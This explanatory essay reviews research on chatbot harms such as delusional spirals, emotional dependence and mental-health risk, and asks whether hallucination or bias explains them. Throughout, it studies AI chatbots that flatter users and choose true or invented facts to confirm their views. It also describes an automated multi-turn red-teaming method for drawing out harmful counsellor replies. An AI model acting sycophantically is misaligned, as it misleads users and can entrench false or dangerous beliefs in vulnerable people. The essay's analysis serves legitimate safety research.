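Researchers have defined hallucination differently for translation, summaries, question answering and other tasks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reduces these definitions to one rule: an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a chosen reference, such as a source document, a database or the real world. The choice of reference can change whether an answer counts as a hallucination. If a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a chatbot answers that he is fictional and has no address, the answer is false according to the passage but true in the real world. The rule excludes claims that the reference can neither confirm nor contradict, so it is slightly narrower than definitions that include unsupported statements.

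None of these definitions depends on what the user does. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) call hallucination a property of the system's output. They point out that the standard classifications give the same label to a falsehood the user noticed and one the user acted on, although only the second is likely to do damage.

Definitions of bias are less settled. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) surveyed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 155 never defined the term. Researchers who do define it usually compare groups. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025), for instance, adopts a definition that begins "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" and traces the disparity to historical inequalities of power. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) makes the same observation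 and argues that the concept of bias can't fully capture what is peculiar about language models.

### Three tests

When someone blames a chatbot for a harm, three questions help to show whether hallucination or bias could explain it:

- The truth test: would the harm remain if every statement the chatbot made were true?
- The equal-treatment test: would it remain if the chatbot treated every group alike?
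- The single-message test: would it remain if a careful reviewer judged each message acceptable by itself?

A perfect fact-checker would not prevent a harm that passes the truth test, and treating all groups equally would not prevent one that passes the equal-treatment test. The single-message test also rules out faults that are neither hallucination nor bias, such as an insult or a recipe for poison. If a harm passes all three tests, the usual remedies would miss it if it occurred, but passing does not prove that it occurs.

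It is easy to see how most of the five proposed harms could occur even if everything a chatbot said were true. A student can lose the ability to plan an essay while a chatbot writes accurate ones, and a thousand people can receive the same accurate answer. Reinforcement of false beliefs is harder to explain, because a user who hears only true statements would seem to end up with true beliefs.

### A chatbot that only tells the truth

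Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that intuition with a mathematical model. (Kartik Chandra, the first author, is not the Chandra who led the 2024 survey of psychological impacts.) The user in the model is Bayesian, which means that they revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The conversation concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model the true answer is "safe". Each round has four steps:

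1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately obtains some facts that bear on the question. The simulations use two per round, like two headlines in the day's news.
3. The chatbot reports one fact, truthfully or otherwise.
4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

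The third step depends on the sycophancy rate, π. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of its facts at random and reports it truthfully. Suppose the day's headlines report that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and that a child had a severe allergic reaction. If the user has just voiced a doubt about the flu shot, a sycophantic reply might mention the allergic reaction, or it might falsely claim that the study did find a link. Nothing in the model makes the chatbot favour "dangerous" over "safe", because a sycophantic reply supports whichever side the user has just taken.

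The update follows Bayes' rule. If r is the chatbot's report and H is one of the two answers, then

new belief in H ∝ (old belief in H) × (probability of hearing r if H were true).

To work out the last term, the user needs some idea of how the chatbot chooses what to report. The model's "naive" user does the arithmetic perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot chooses impartially.

Kartik Chandra and colleagues call a delusional spiral catastrophic if the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. The 99% threshold represents the confidence at which a person might cancel a vaccination. They started each user at 50% and ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1.

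An impartial chatbot almost never caused a catastrophic spiral, but it occasionally did when it happened to report a run of misleading facts. When the sycophantic chatbot could fabricate, the rate of catastrophic spirals rose with π and reached 50% at π = 1. At that point its reports carry no information about the world, so users are as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

A second chatbot fabricated information at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused catastrophic spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every π above zero. This comparison is the model's best evidence that agreement does harm beyond that of falsehood. A random fabrication may push the user either way, but a sycophantic one pushes them further in the direction they already lean, which makes them more likely to voice the same opinion next time.

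The test of truthfulness used a third chatbot, which could report only true facts but could choose which ones. Catastrophic spirals became less common, but even at π = 0.1 they were significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot.

Kartik Chandra and colleagues also modelled a warned user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as the conversation goes on. Warnings helped a great deal. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the chart for warned users has an axis that runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. The rate for warned users was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but it declined at higher π because constant flattery is easy to detect. Warned users fared worse with the truthful sycophant than with the fabricating one, probably because selected facts are harder to detect statistically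 than fabrications.

### A worked example

The paper presents its results as charts, but its settings are simple enough that we did the following calculation by hand. Each fact points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5. If the falsehood were correct, those probabilities would be reversed, so a fact that points to the falsehood multiplies the odds on it by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and a fact that points to the truth divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% needs to hear at least 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it for their belief in it to pass 99%, because 12 gives odds of 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1.

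An impartial chatbot shows a fact that supports the falsehood in 40% of rounds. A fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot chooses between two facts, so it can confirm the user's opinion if either fact supports it. When the user has stated the falsehood, both facts point to the truth with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 36%, so the chatbot can confirm the false opinion in the other 64% of rounds. When the user has stated the truth, the chatbot can confirm it in 84% of rounds.

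Let q be the user's belief in the falsehood, which is also how often they state it. The chance that the next fact supports the falsehood is then

0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.

At q = 50% this comes to 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot, so the sycophantic chatbot does no harm on average at first. But the chance rises with q, and it passes 50% when q passes about 71%. On average, users below that level drift towards the truth and users above it drift away. Three misleading facts in a row at the start are enough to bring a user to 77%, and this would happen to about 9% of users.

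The table extends the calculation to other chatbots. Its last column gives the share of users who would ever reach 99% belief in the falsehood if the conversation had no time limit, so the figures are somewhat higher than they would be for 100 rounds.

| Chatbot | Belief above which the user drifts towards the falsehood | Users who ever become 99% sure of it |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | None | 0.8% |
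| Truthful, sycophantic half the time | 92% | 6% |
| Truthful, always sycophantic | 71% | 15% |
| Fabricating, sycophantic half the time | 60% | 31% |
| Fabricating, always sycophantic | 50% | 50% |

In this model, stopping fabrication prevents about four-fifths of the false certainty caused by chatbots that are sycophantic half the time. The remainder is still about eight times what an impartial chatbot would cause, so sycophancy does harm even without fabrication.

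### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, the user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot. If they also heard one impartial fact per round from another source, such as a newspaper or a relative, the tipping point for the fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot would rise from 71% to 92%. With two such facts per round, there would be no tipping point. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot is therefore dangerous mainly to people who have few other sources or have stopped listening to them. Real people also choose their sources, and a newspaper chosen for its agreeable views would protect them less than impartial facts would.

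The results also depend on how the user chooses which opinion to state, and people don't usually choose at random. If the user always stated whichever answer they thought more likely, the tipping point would fall to 50%, and 27% of users would eventually become certain of the falsehood, up from 15%. If they tossed a coin each round to decide which side to argue, the truthful sycophant would show them misleading facts in 40% of rounds, the same as an impartial chatbot. In this model, someone who regularly asks a sycophantic chatbot for the case against their own view gets most of the benefit of an impartial one.

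The 50% starting point favors the paper's conclusion, since many delusions begin as ideas that the person thinks unlikely. Of users who start out 12% confident in the falsehood, about one in 1,200 would ever reach 99% with the fully sycophantic truthful chatbot, compared with about one in 1,000 using an impartial chatbot. Such users mostly state the truth, so the sycophantic chatbot mostly confirms the truth. Kartik Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rates without changing how the conditions compare, but for this chatbot the difference seems to vanish once that belief is strong enough. The extra danger is to people who are already undecided or lean toward the falsehood.

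The paper uses two facts per round for convenience, and this has the opposite effect. On most disputed questions, a chatbot could mention dozens of true things. With ten facts to choose from, at least one would support the falsehood in 99.4% of rounds, and a truthful sycophant could mislead almost as freely as one that makes facts up. But the model assumes new and independent facts in every round, while in real life they run out. An ideal reasoner who heard about the same allergic reaction for the tenth time would give it no further weight.

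Most questions also have more than two possible answers. A person who starts out worried about vaccines can settle on many intermediate views, such as that one vaccine is risky for one group, and some of these are true. Selected facts might leave someone with a belief that is too narrow rather than wrong.

The paper treats its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, which is doubtful. Real people reason worse, but they also get bored, forget what the chatbot told them, and hold on to old opinions despite new evidence, and any of these could protect them. Only studies of people can show how well they resist.

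### An experiment with true examples

Batista and Griffiths (2026) ran such an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They distinguish hallucination, which introduces falsehoods, from sycophancy, which selects what the user sees. In their mathematical argument, a chatbot produces examples as if the user's hypothesis were correct. The average belief across many users does not change, because the chatbot only returns each user's assumptions. But each user who keeps getting examples based on one hypothesis becomes more confident in it.

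The experiment used a classic puzzle from psychology. A chatbot showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then showed them another set of numbers. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these sets. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, or 2, 8, 14, which fits only the true rule.

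| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on choosing (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth condition, researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking without telling it how to choose numbers, and 11.8% of participants found the rule.

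Losing confidence is an improvement for someone who has guessed wrongly. People who saw confirming examples became more confident, and most of them were wrong, even though every example was valid. This is direct evidence from human participants that true information can still harm people's beliefs. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

The evidence is stronger for the effect on confidence than for the effect on discovery. The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant, and the contrast between random examples and the default chatbot, though large, came from an exploratory analysis. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random condition (16.1%) than in the confirming one (1.8%). The task took about five minutes and was unrelated to participants' lives, so the experiment demonstrates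 the mechanism on a small scale but can't show that it leads to lasting false beliefs.

### Equal treatment and unequal harm

The equal-treatment test is easier for a harmful chatbot to pass. Kartik Chandra and colleagues model a single user, with no groups, and that user can still become certain of a falsehood. A company could remove every difference between groups by making its chatbot flatter everybody equally, and each user would face the same risk as before. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a report from two international standards bodies, gives the extreme example of a recruitment policy that rejects every candidate, which is unbiased but does not help qualified people.

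A chatbot that treats all users alike can still harm some more than others. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a model to simulate users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or a tendency to psychosis. The simulated users held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another model scored how concerning the replies were. The scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and much lower for simulated healthy adults who approached the chatbots with the same kinds of aim. The researchers' explanation is that support which suits most people can reinforce a particular vulnerability. For example, a chatbot's agreement may reassure one user but strengthen another's belief that strangers are following them.

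Under the definition quoted earlier, which includes unequal outcomes, this pattern may well count as bias, although it is debatable whether people with psychosis form a "social group" in the intended sense. Either way, making outcomes equal would not by itself end the harm, because a chatbot could harm everyone to the same degree. Protecting vulnerable people might even require unequal treatment, such as more caution towards a user who shows signs of mania.

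Safeguards can reintroduce bias because people show distress in different ways. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite an American survey in which men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women, symptoms that the standard criteria for depression emphasise less. A safeguard that responds only to an explicit statement of despair would then miss more men, and Peart and colleagues conclude that it "protects some users worse than others". Their own experiment used a single invented user, so it did not measure differences between groups. The argument is plausible, and a bias in who gets protection could also be a systemic harm to those who don't.

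### When every message looks acceptable

*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes long conversations about mental health in which the risk comes from dependence that forms gradually through empathy and comfort, without any obvious violation. A reviewer who read any one of the chatbot's kind replies on its own would probably approve it. This is hard to demonstrate, because somebody has to judge the messages separately and then together.

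Peart and colleagues came close to doing so. With three mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday matters, such as cooking and messages to a friend, and included five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version the user mentioned all five in the last message, and in another the user mentioned one every five turns. A typical remark was "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The support workers decided what a good final reply would do in each case, from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside. A model then classified the replies from six chatbots.

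GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in 59% of conversations when all the signs appeared together, but in only 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick fell from between 26% and 41% to between 3% and 6%. The two Claude models fell much less, with Claude Sonnet 5 dropping nine points to 59% and Claude Opus 5 dropping ten points to 87%. The support workers hardly changed their expectations. Only one of them accepted a weaker response, in one of the nine scenarios.

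A reply that helps with dinner but ignores a remark about poor sleep can look fine on its own and still seem careless to someone who has read the four earlier remarks. Whether a reply is acceptable therefore depends on how much of the conversation the reviewer reads, and a filter that checks messages one at a time has the least context. However, the experiment measured missed chances to help, not harm to people. The researchers tested the models without a system prompt and with reasoning turned off, so the companies' own products may behave differently.

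Weilnhammer and colleagues offer more mixed evidence. They describe replies that look helpful in isolation but become harmful over several turns, and concern scores rose as conversations went on. But the average score of the separate turns correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation (1 would be a perfect match), so rating turns separately would have identified most of the same bad conversations. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke a failure, which may explain part of the rise.

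In another experiment, the team took the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 out of 10 for concern and replaced it with a safer one. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than they would otherwise have been. This lasting but small effect fits the idea that no single reply causes most of the harm. But a reply that scores 7 is hardly acceptable by itself, and a strict filter might have caught it, so many of these conversations contained both a systemic problem and an individually bad reply.

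### Where the boundary blurs

Some would say selective truth is simply bias. ISO/IEC defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of "certain objects, people, or groups", and counts representation as treatment. A chatbot that mentions only the facts that suit the user treats some facts differently from others, so it is biased by this definition. Both modelling teams also use the word. Batista and Griffiths, for example, call sycophancy "a bias in the selection of the data people see".

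This objection uses the word "bias" correctly, but the definition is so broad that it also covers a program that sorts galaxies by type, and the same document says that classification is impossible without bias. Someone checking for bias between groups would compare the replies given to men and women, or to people of different religions, and would find nothing wrong with a chatbot that selected facts to suit every user equally. The usual checks can therefore miss the harm even when the chatbot's behaviour is correctly called bias.

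Some broader uses of the word "bias" do overlap with these harms. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, list five kinds of bias in AI. Most concern data or errors that are uneven across groups, but "deployment bias" arises when people use a system in a setting it wasn't designed for, which they say can lead to overreliance. Someone who uses the term this way could describe handing over one's judgement as a result of bias and still agree with everything else about how it happens.

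A stronger objection is that sycophancy often involves endorsing false claims. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the term "factual sycophancy" for cases where a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false, because the user seems to believe it. An example is a chatbot that agrees with a user that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Under the rule Liu and colleagues propose, this reply is a hallucination because it contains a false claim. But they also distinguish hallucination from "incentive errors", in which training leads a model to give confident answers despite its own uncertainty. The reply arguably fits both descriptions, and their definition does not settle which one applies.

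Sycophancy need not involve a false statement. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with false claims from uncritically agreeing with opinions and from mirroring emotions, such as by adding to a user's indignation. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy by a loss of independent judgement rather than by factual error. Much flattery is also hard to classify as true or false. In the conversations of people who had been through delusional spirals, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user.

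Nobody has a good estimate of how much real sycophancy depends on falsehood. A 2025 test, summarised by Batista and Griffiths, found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a change from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The test used medical and mathematical questions with known answers, where falsehoods are easiest to spot. Kartik Chandra and colleagues took their rough sycophancy rate for real models, 50% to 70%, from the same test. That range probably overstates how often chatbots push users towards falsehoods, since most of the sycophantic cases did not involve a switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

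*Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that hallucination and sycophancy are mathematically the same problem. In its analysis, both arise when a model can't distinguish the real goal from something easier to observe, such as agreement instead of honesty in sycophancy, or fluency or confidence instead of accuracy in hallucination. If that is correct, one improvement in training might reduce both, but they could still affect users differently. By our calculation from the settings in Kartik Chandra's model, a chatbot that always fabricated at random would make about 23% of naive users 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds, compared with about 50% for one that always fabricated to agree with them.

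The boundary is therefore clearest for loss of skill and convergence, which can occur without false statements or differences between groups. It is also clear for emotional dependence, although a chatbot that comforts a user by falsely claiming to miss them is hallucinating too. It is least clear for false beliefs, because a real conversation may combine an invented study, a careful selection of true ones and months of praise. Deleting the invented study from the transcript would show what the chatbot could have said without lying, but not how sure the user would have become without that study. Dividing the blame between hallucination and sycophancy requires knowing both.

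## What evidence would support or refute a claimed harm

Researchers can't observe how a person's life would have gone without the chatbot, so they can only compare different people, or the same people at different times. The right comparison depends on the claim. A claim of systemic harm has four parts, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

Take the claim that chatbots make health anxiety worse. A woman who worries about her heart describes her symptoms to a chatbot every evening, and it reassures her. Testing the claim means answering four questions:

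1. Behaviour: does the chatbot really reassure her whenever she asks?
2. Change: does the reassurance change her, for instance by making her want more of it the next evening?
3. Build-up: does the change grow as she keeps using the chatbot?
4. Net effect: is she worse off than she would have been without it?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the claim fails. If the change doesn't build up, the chatbot may still do harm, but the harm isn't systemic. The fourth question is the easiest to forget. Without the chatbot, the woman might have phoned her doctor, or she might have spent the same evenings reading about heart attacks.

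Evidence about how a chatbot responds is often treated as evidence about how it affects users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80% in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. This is useful evidence about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether users became less delusional, less suicidal or less attached to ChatGPT.

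### What each kind of study can answer

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | Whether a harm would follow from stated assumptions | Whether real people fit the assumptions |
| Simulated users | How a chatbot behaves under controlled conditions | Whether any person changes |
| Log study | How chatbots and users behave in real conversations | What happened to the users afterwards |
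| Survey | What people feel, do and notice | Which came first, the chatbot or the problem |
| Following people over time | Whether a change comes after use and grows with it | Whether something else caused both |
| Randomised trial | Whether the chatbot caused a change | Harms that are rare or slow |
| Health records | How often clinicians record a serious illness | Chatbot use that nobody wrote down |
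| Case report | What happened to one person, in detail | How common it is, and what caused it |

Researchers can use a simulation to refute an argument without any data. Kartik Chandra and colleagues did this with the idea that a truthful chatbot must be safe, but their simulations can't show how often a chatbot misleads real people.

Log studies can cover many conversations (1.5 million in one case), and researchers can partly make up for their gaps by combining them with other study designs. For example, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports both a study of how people use ChatGPT and a randomised trial.

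Surveys can also ask about other people, which helps when those affected can't see the problem themselves. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, reports a survey of 4,156 readers on whether anyone close to them had shown signs of "AI psychosis", a popular name for psychosis that seems connected with chatbot use. They reported 77 cases, or roughly one person in 8,000 if each reader had about 150 people in mind. To check the method, readers also answered how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael, and the results came close to the known rates. This check supports the counting more than the diagnoses, since psychosis is much harder to recognize in a friend than a name is.

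Case reports and health records are most useful for severe illness. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found that chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis in 28 of 215,712 patients at one American medical centre. However, clinicians' notes mention chatbots only if somebody brings them up.

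### Why tests of single replies are not enough

Most safety tests examine behaviour, many of them by grading one reply at a time. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), mostly clinicians and researchers at King's College London, argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that this is the wrong place to look for danger. They compare grading the final output to running an alcohol programme only for people who already have jaundice.

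They argue partly from timing, citing research in which chatbots' displays of empathy and talk of a "relationship" usually first appeared after the second turn and then built up. Grading only the first reply would miss this pattern, and grading only the last wouldn't show where it began. They point out that medical schools assess trainee doctors by watching them through a whole interview with an actor.

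In October 2025, for example, OpenAI published results from testing its models on difficult conversations in which users sought instructions for suicide or self-harm. According to Morrin and colleagues, the test ran to 40 turns, and the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation got longer. The October version was more consistent, and OpenAI says its latest models are over 95% reliable in long conversations. A test with one message per conversation could not have detected the decline or confirmed the improvement.

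Morrin and colleagues also argue that a person can get worse even when every message is harmless. The person may sleep less, withdraw from friends or be unable to stop using the chatbot. Grading replies won't detect this, however many turns it covers. Morrin and colleagues still want checks on single replies for acute dangers, such as when a user asks for a method of suicide.

Longer tests cost more, and many tests stop at five turns. Morrin and colleagues suggest calibrating these short tests against long real transcripts. If a chatbot's behaviour at turn five predicted its behaviour at turn three hundred, the short test would be good enough.

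### A multi-turn test, step by step

*MHSafeEval* (Suhyun Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) is an automated test for harm over a whole conversation in which the chatbot plays a counsellor. It combines Zhang and colleagues' four roles, from perpetrator to enabler, with seven kinds of harm, such as gaslighting, blaming the client and encouraging dependence. This gives 28 combinations to search for.

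1. The software chooses a combination, such as an enabler of dependence, and one of 58 client profiles. Each profile describes a person's core beliefs, emotions and habits.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the client. It talks with the counsellor for up to ten turns and tries to draw out the chosen harm while remaining believable.
3. GPT-4o mini also acts as the judge. It scores the whole conversation for severity from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more counts as a failure by the counsellor.
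4. If the counsellor hasn't failed, the software uses the judge's comments to revise the client's approach, perhaps by adding past failures or more distress. Then it tries again, with at most five rounds of revision.
5. An archive keeps the worst conversation found for each combination and steers the search towards combinations it has explored less.

The search produced a failure in at least 91% of cases for each of the eight models tested. When Lee and colleagues removed the multi-turn conversation, the failure rate fell from 98% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 92% to 15% for Llama 3.1. This is good evidence that short tests miss failures that longer ones can find.

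The high rates need careful reading because they count searches, not conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in 60% of first attempts and in 94% of cases once the software could revise and retry. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of producing a failure, three attempts would produce at least one failure 94% of the time, even without revision. The attempts surely weren't independent, but some of the increase probably came from repetition alone.

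The threshold for counting a reply as a failure is also low. In one example with a severity of 2, the client says overdosing isn't really dangerous, and the counsellor remarks that the client doesn't seem too concerned about the risks and asks why. A supervisor might well criticise that reply for leaving the claim uncorrected, but it is far less serious than an injury. The example comes from one of the three combinations on which human annotators agreed least.

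Refusing to continue didn't keep a model from failing either. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate, at 86%, and a failure rate of 97%. Refusal may also not be the kindest outcome. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets tricky. They cite research linking premature endings in psychotherapy with worse outcomes, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove chatbot refusals do harm.

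Lee and colleagues left out the largest models because of the cost. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator, covered more of the market, running over 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants. It found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggle with more ambiguous requests, such as role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic shared anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic.

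Simulated users, however realistic, can't show whether a chatbot makes people lose sleep or stop seeing friends. Their reactions also depend on their instructions. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that follows a fixed emotional sequence. It begins tentatively, grows more blaming and angry, challenges the chatbot, and ends by restating its position in a weary, final tone. Each stage depends only on how far the conversation has progressed, so even an excellent reply at the halfway point would not prevent the outburst scheduled next. This design is reasonable for a stress test, and Deng and colleagues explain that they did not aim to replicate real users in full, but it can't show whether a better reply would have calmed a person down.

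A real transcript may also fail to show a person's state of mind. Morrin and colleagues note that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes the ones who say the least. They propose asking people after each conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, and recording how they sleep that night. These measures would be a real advance if researchers also tested whether bad scores predict bad outcomes months later.

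### Who becomes a heavy user

Heavy users of chatbots could be lonelier or more deluded than light users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* raises the possibility that people with emerging psychosis, loneliness or difficult relationships seek out chatbots for company. Heavy use would then be an early sign of the problem rather than its cause. Reverse causation of this kind can make chatbots appear to have a large effect that they don't have.

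A survey can find more loneliness among heavy chatbot users even if chatbot use has no effect on loneliness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of them become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the others. There would then be 180 heavy users, of whom 100 (56%) are lonely, and 820 light users, of whom 100 (12%) are lonely. Loneliness would be more than four times as common among the heavy users.

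Following people over time helps researchers study loneliness, because they can measure it before chatbot use begins. It helps less with psychosis, which can develop for months before anyone recognises it. If a man starts talking to a chatbot all night in March and is diagnosed in June, the chatbot use will appear to have come first, even if his psychosis began before March.

People who choose to use chatbots heavily differ from those who don't, a problem known as self-selection. For example, someone who has just lost a job has more time to chat and more reason to feel low. Researchers can adjust for the job loss if they asked about it, but not for differences they didn't measure, such as how a person's marriage was going.

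Comparing people who use chatbots different amounts only partly solves this problem. If a harm builds up with use, heavier users should be harmed more, and a study that found no such pattern would count against the claim. Finding the pattern is weaker evidence, because people usually choose how much they use chatbots. In the invented example above, the heaviest users are also the loneliest, but their loneliness may have led them to use chatbots more.

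A randomised trial can still include comparisons that were not randomised. For example, a trial may randomly assign people to one of two chatbots and then let them talk for as long as they like. The comparison between the chatbots is fair, but a comparison between heavy and light users is no better than a survey, because the participants chose how much to chat. Deng and colleagues cite a four-week randomised trial that links intensive chatbot use with loneliness and dependence. That link is stronger evidence of harm if the researchers, rather than the participants, decided how intensive the use would be.

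To test whether more chatbot use causes more harm, researchers could ask a random half of heavy users to cut their time by half. They would also have to decide which kinds of use to count, since an hour spent discussing whether the neighbours are spying could plausibly lead to a delusion, while an hour spent fixing a spreadsheet could not.

### Compared with what, and for how long

A chatbot's net effect depends on what people would otherwise use or do. A trial that compares a flattering chatbot with a more critical one can show that flattery is harmful, which is the most useful result for a company deciding how to train its next model. It can't show that people would be better off with no chatbot, because both groups have one. Comparing a chatbot with a search engine, a waiting list or a weekly call from a volunteer might give a different result each time, since a chatbot could easily be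 worse than a good friend but better than being alone.

A comparison group also protects against mistaking recovery for benefit. People often turn to a chatbot during a bad week, and they usually feel better with time. A user who feels better a month later might have improved more without the chatbot. Studies that only compare users before and after can therefore miss a harm, or show a harm that doesn't exist. But it is becoming difficult to keep a comparison group free of chatbots, because some members will use one anyway, which makes any real effect look smaller.

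Short trials can also miss harms that build up slowly. Suppose a chatbot steadily lowers people's well-being by half a standard deviation over a year, which most psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. After four weeks the drop would be only about 0.04 standard deviations. A trial with 500 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations, so it would very probably miss the drop. Detecting the four-week difference with the same reliability would take over 10,000 people in each group.

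A short trial that finds no harm is decent evidence against a rapid harm but almost none against a slow one. Researchers also can't reliably estimate a year's harm by multiplying the first month's effect by twelve, because early effects can fade as the novelty wears off or as people learn how much weight to give the chatbot's advice. Short trials would be more informative if researchers contacted the participants again after a year, even though many people in the comparison group would have started using chatbots by then.

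### Cases that would have happened anyway

ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined earlier studies and estimated that 26.6 in every 100,000 people aged 18 to 64 develop a psychotic disorder each year. For a billion users, that gives

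1,000,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 266,000 new cases a year, or about 5,100 a week.

These cases would coincide with chatbot use even if chatbots were harmless. If one user in a hundred talks with ChatGPT for hours a day, that group alone would have about 2,660 new cases a year, or seven a day. Many of these people would leave long transcripts full of delusions, because people who are becoming psychotic tend to talk about what is on their minds.

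The 266,000 figure is a rough estimate. The statistical margin runs from 220,000 to 317,000, but the real uncertainty is larger because rates varied widely from place to place and 79% of the studies came from Europe, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world. Those users may also differ from the general population in age and health.

OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of trouble. The last column applies the October 2025 shares to a billion users, which assumes the shares haven't changed.

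| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number among a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. All three numbers are large enough to justify effort on safeguards whether or not chatbots contributed, because a person planning suicide needs a good reply either way.

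OpenAI's figure of 700,000 is about 137 times the 5,100 new cases of psychosis expected each week, but the two figures measure different things. The 5,100 includes each person only once, when the illness begins, while OpenAI's figure includes mania and people who have been ill for years. *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, a blog post by Masley (2025), gives worldwide totals of 24 million people with schizophrenia and 40 million with bipolar disorder, together about 0.8% of humanity. A billion typical people would therefore include 8 million with one of these conditions. If one in eleven of those 8 million showed some sign of psychosis or mania in a given week, they would account for the whole 700,000.

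Many of the flagged users may also be well. OpenAI warns that its detection has to tolerate some false positives, as a screening test for a rare disease does. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.02% of users truly show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would flag 0.066% of users, close to OpenAI's figure, and about three-quarters of them would be false alarms. Even clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in these conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

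This evidence does not rule out that chatbots cause psychosis. If they raised its incidence by 10%, 26,600 more people would fall ill every year. If each showed signs for ten weeks, the share showing signs in a given week would rise from 0.07% to about 0.0705%. OpenAI could not distinguish that rise from the effect of a small change in its detector, and newspapers could not tell the additional cases from the seven a day that would have happened anyway.

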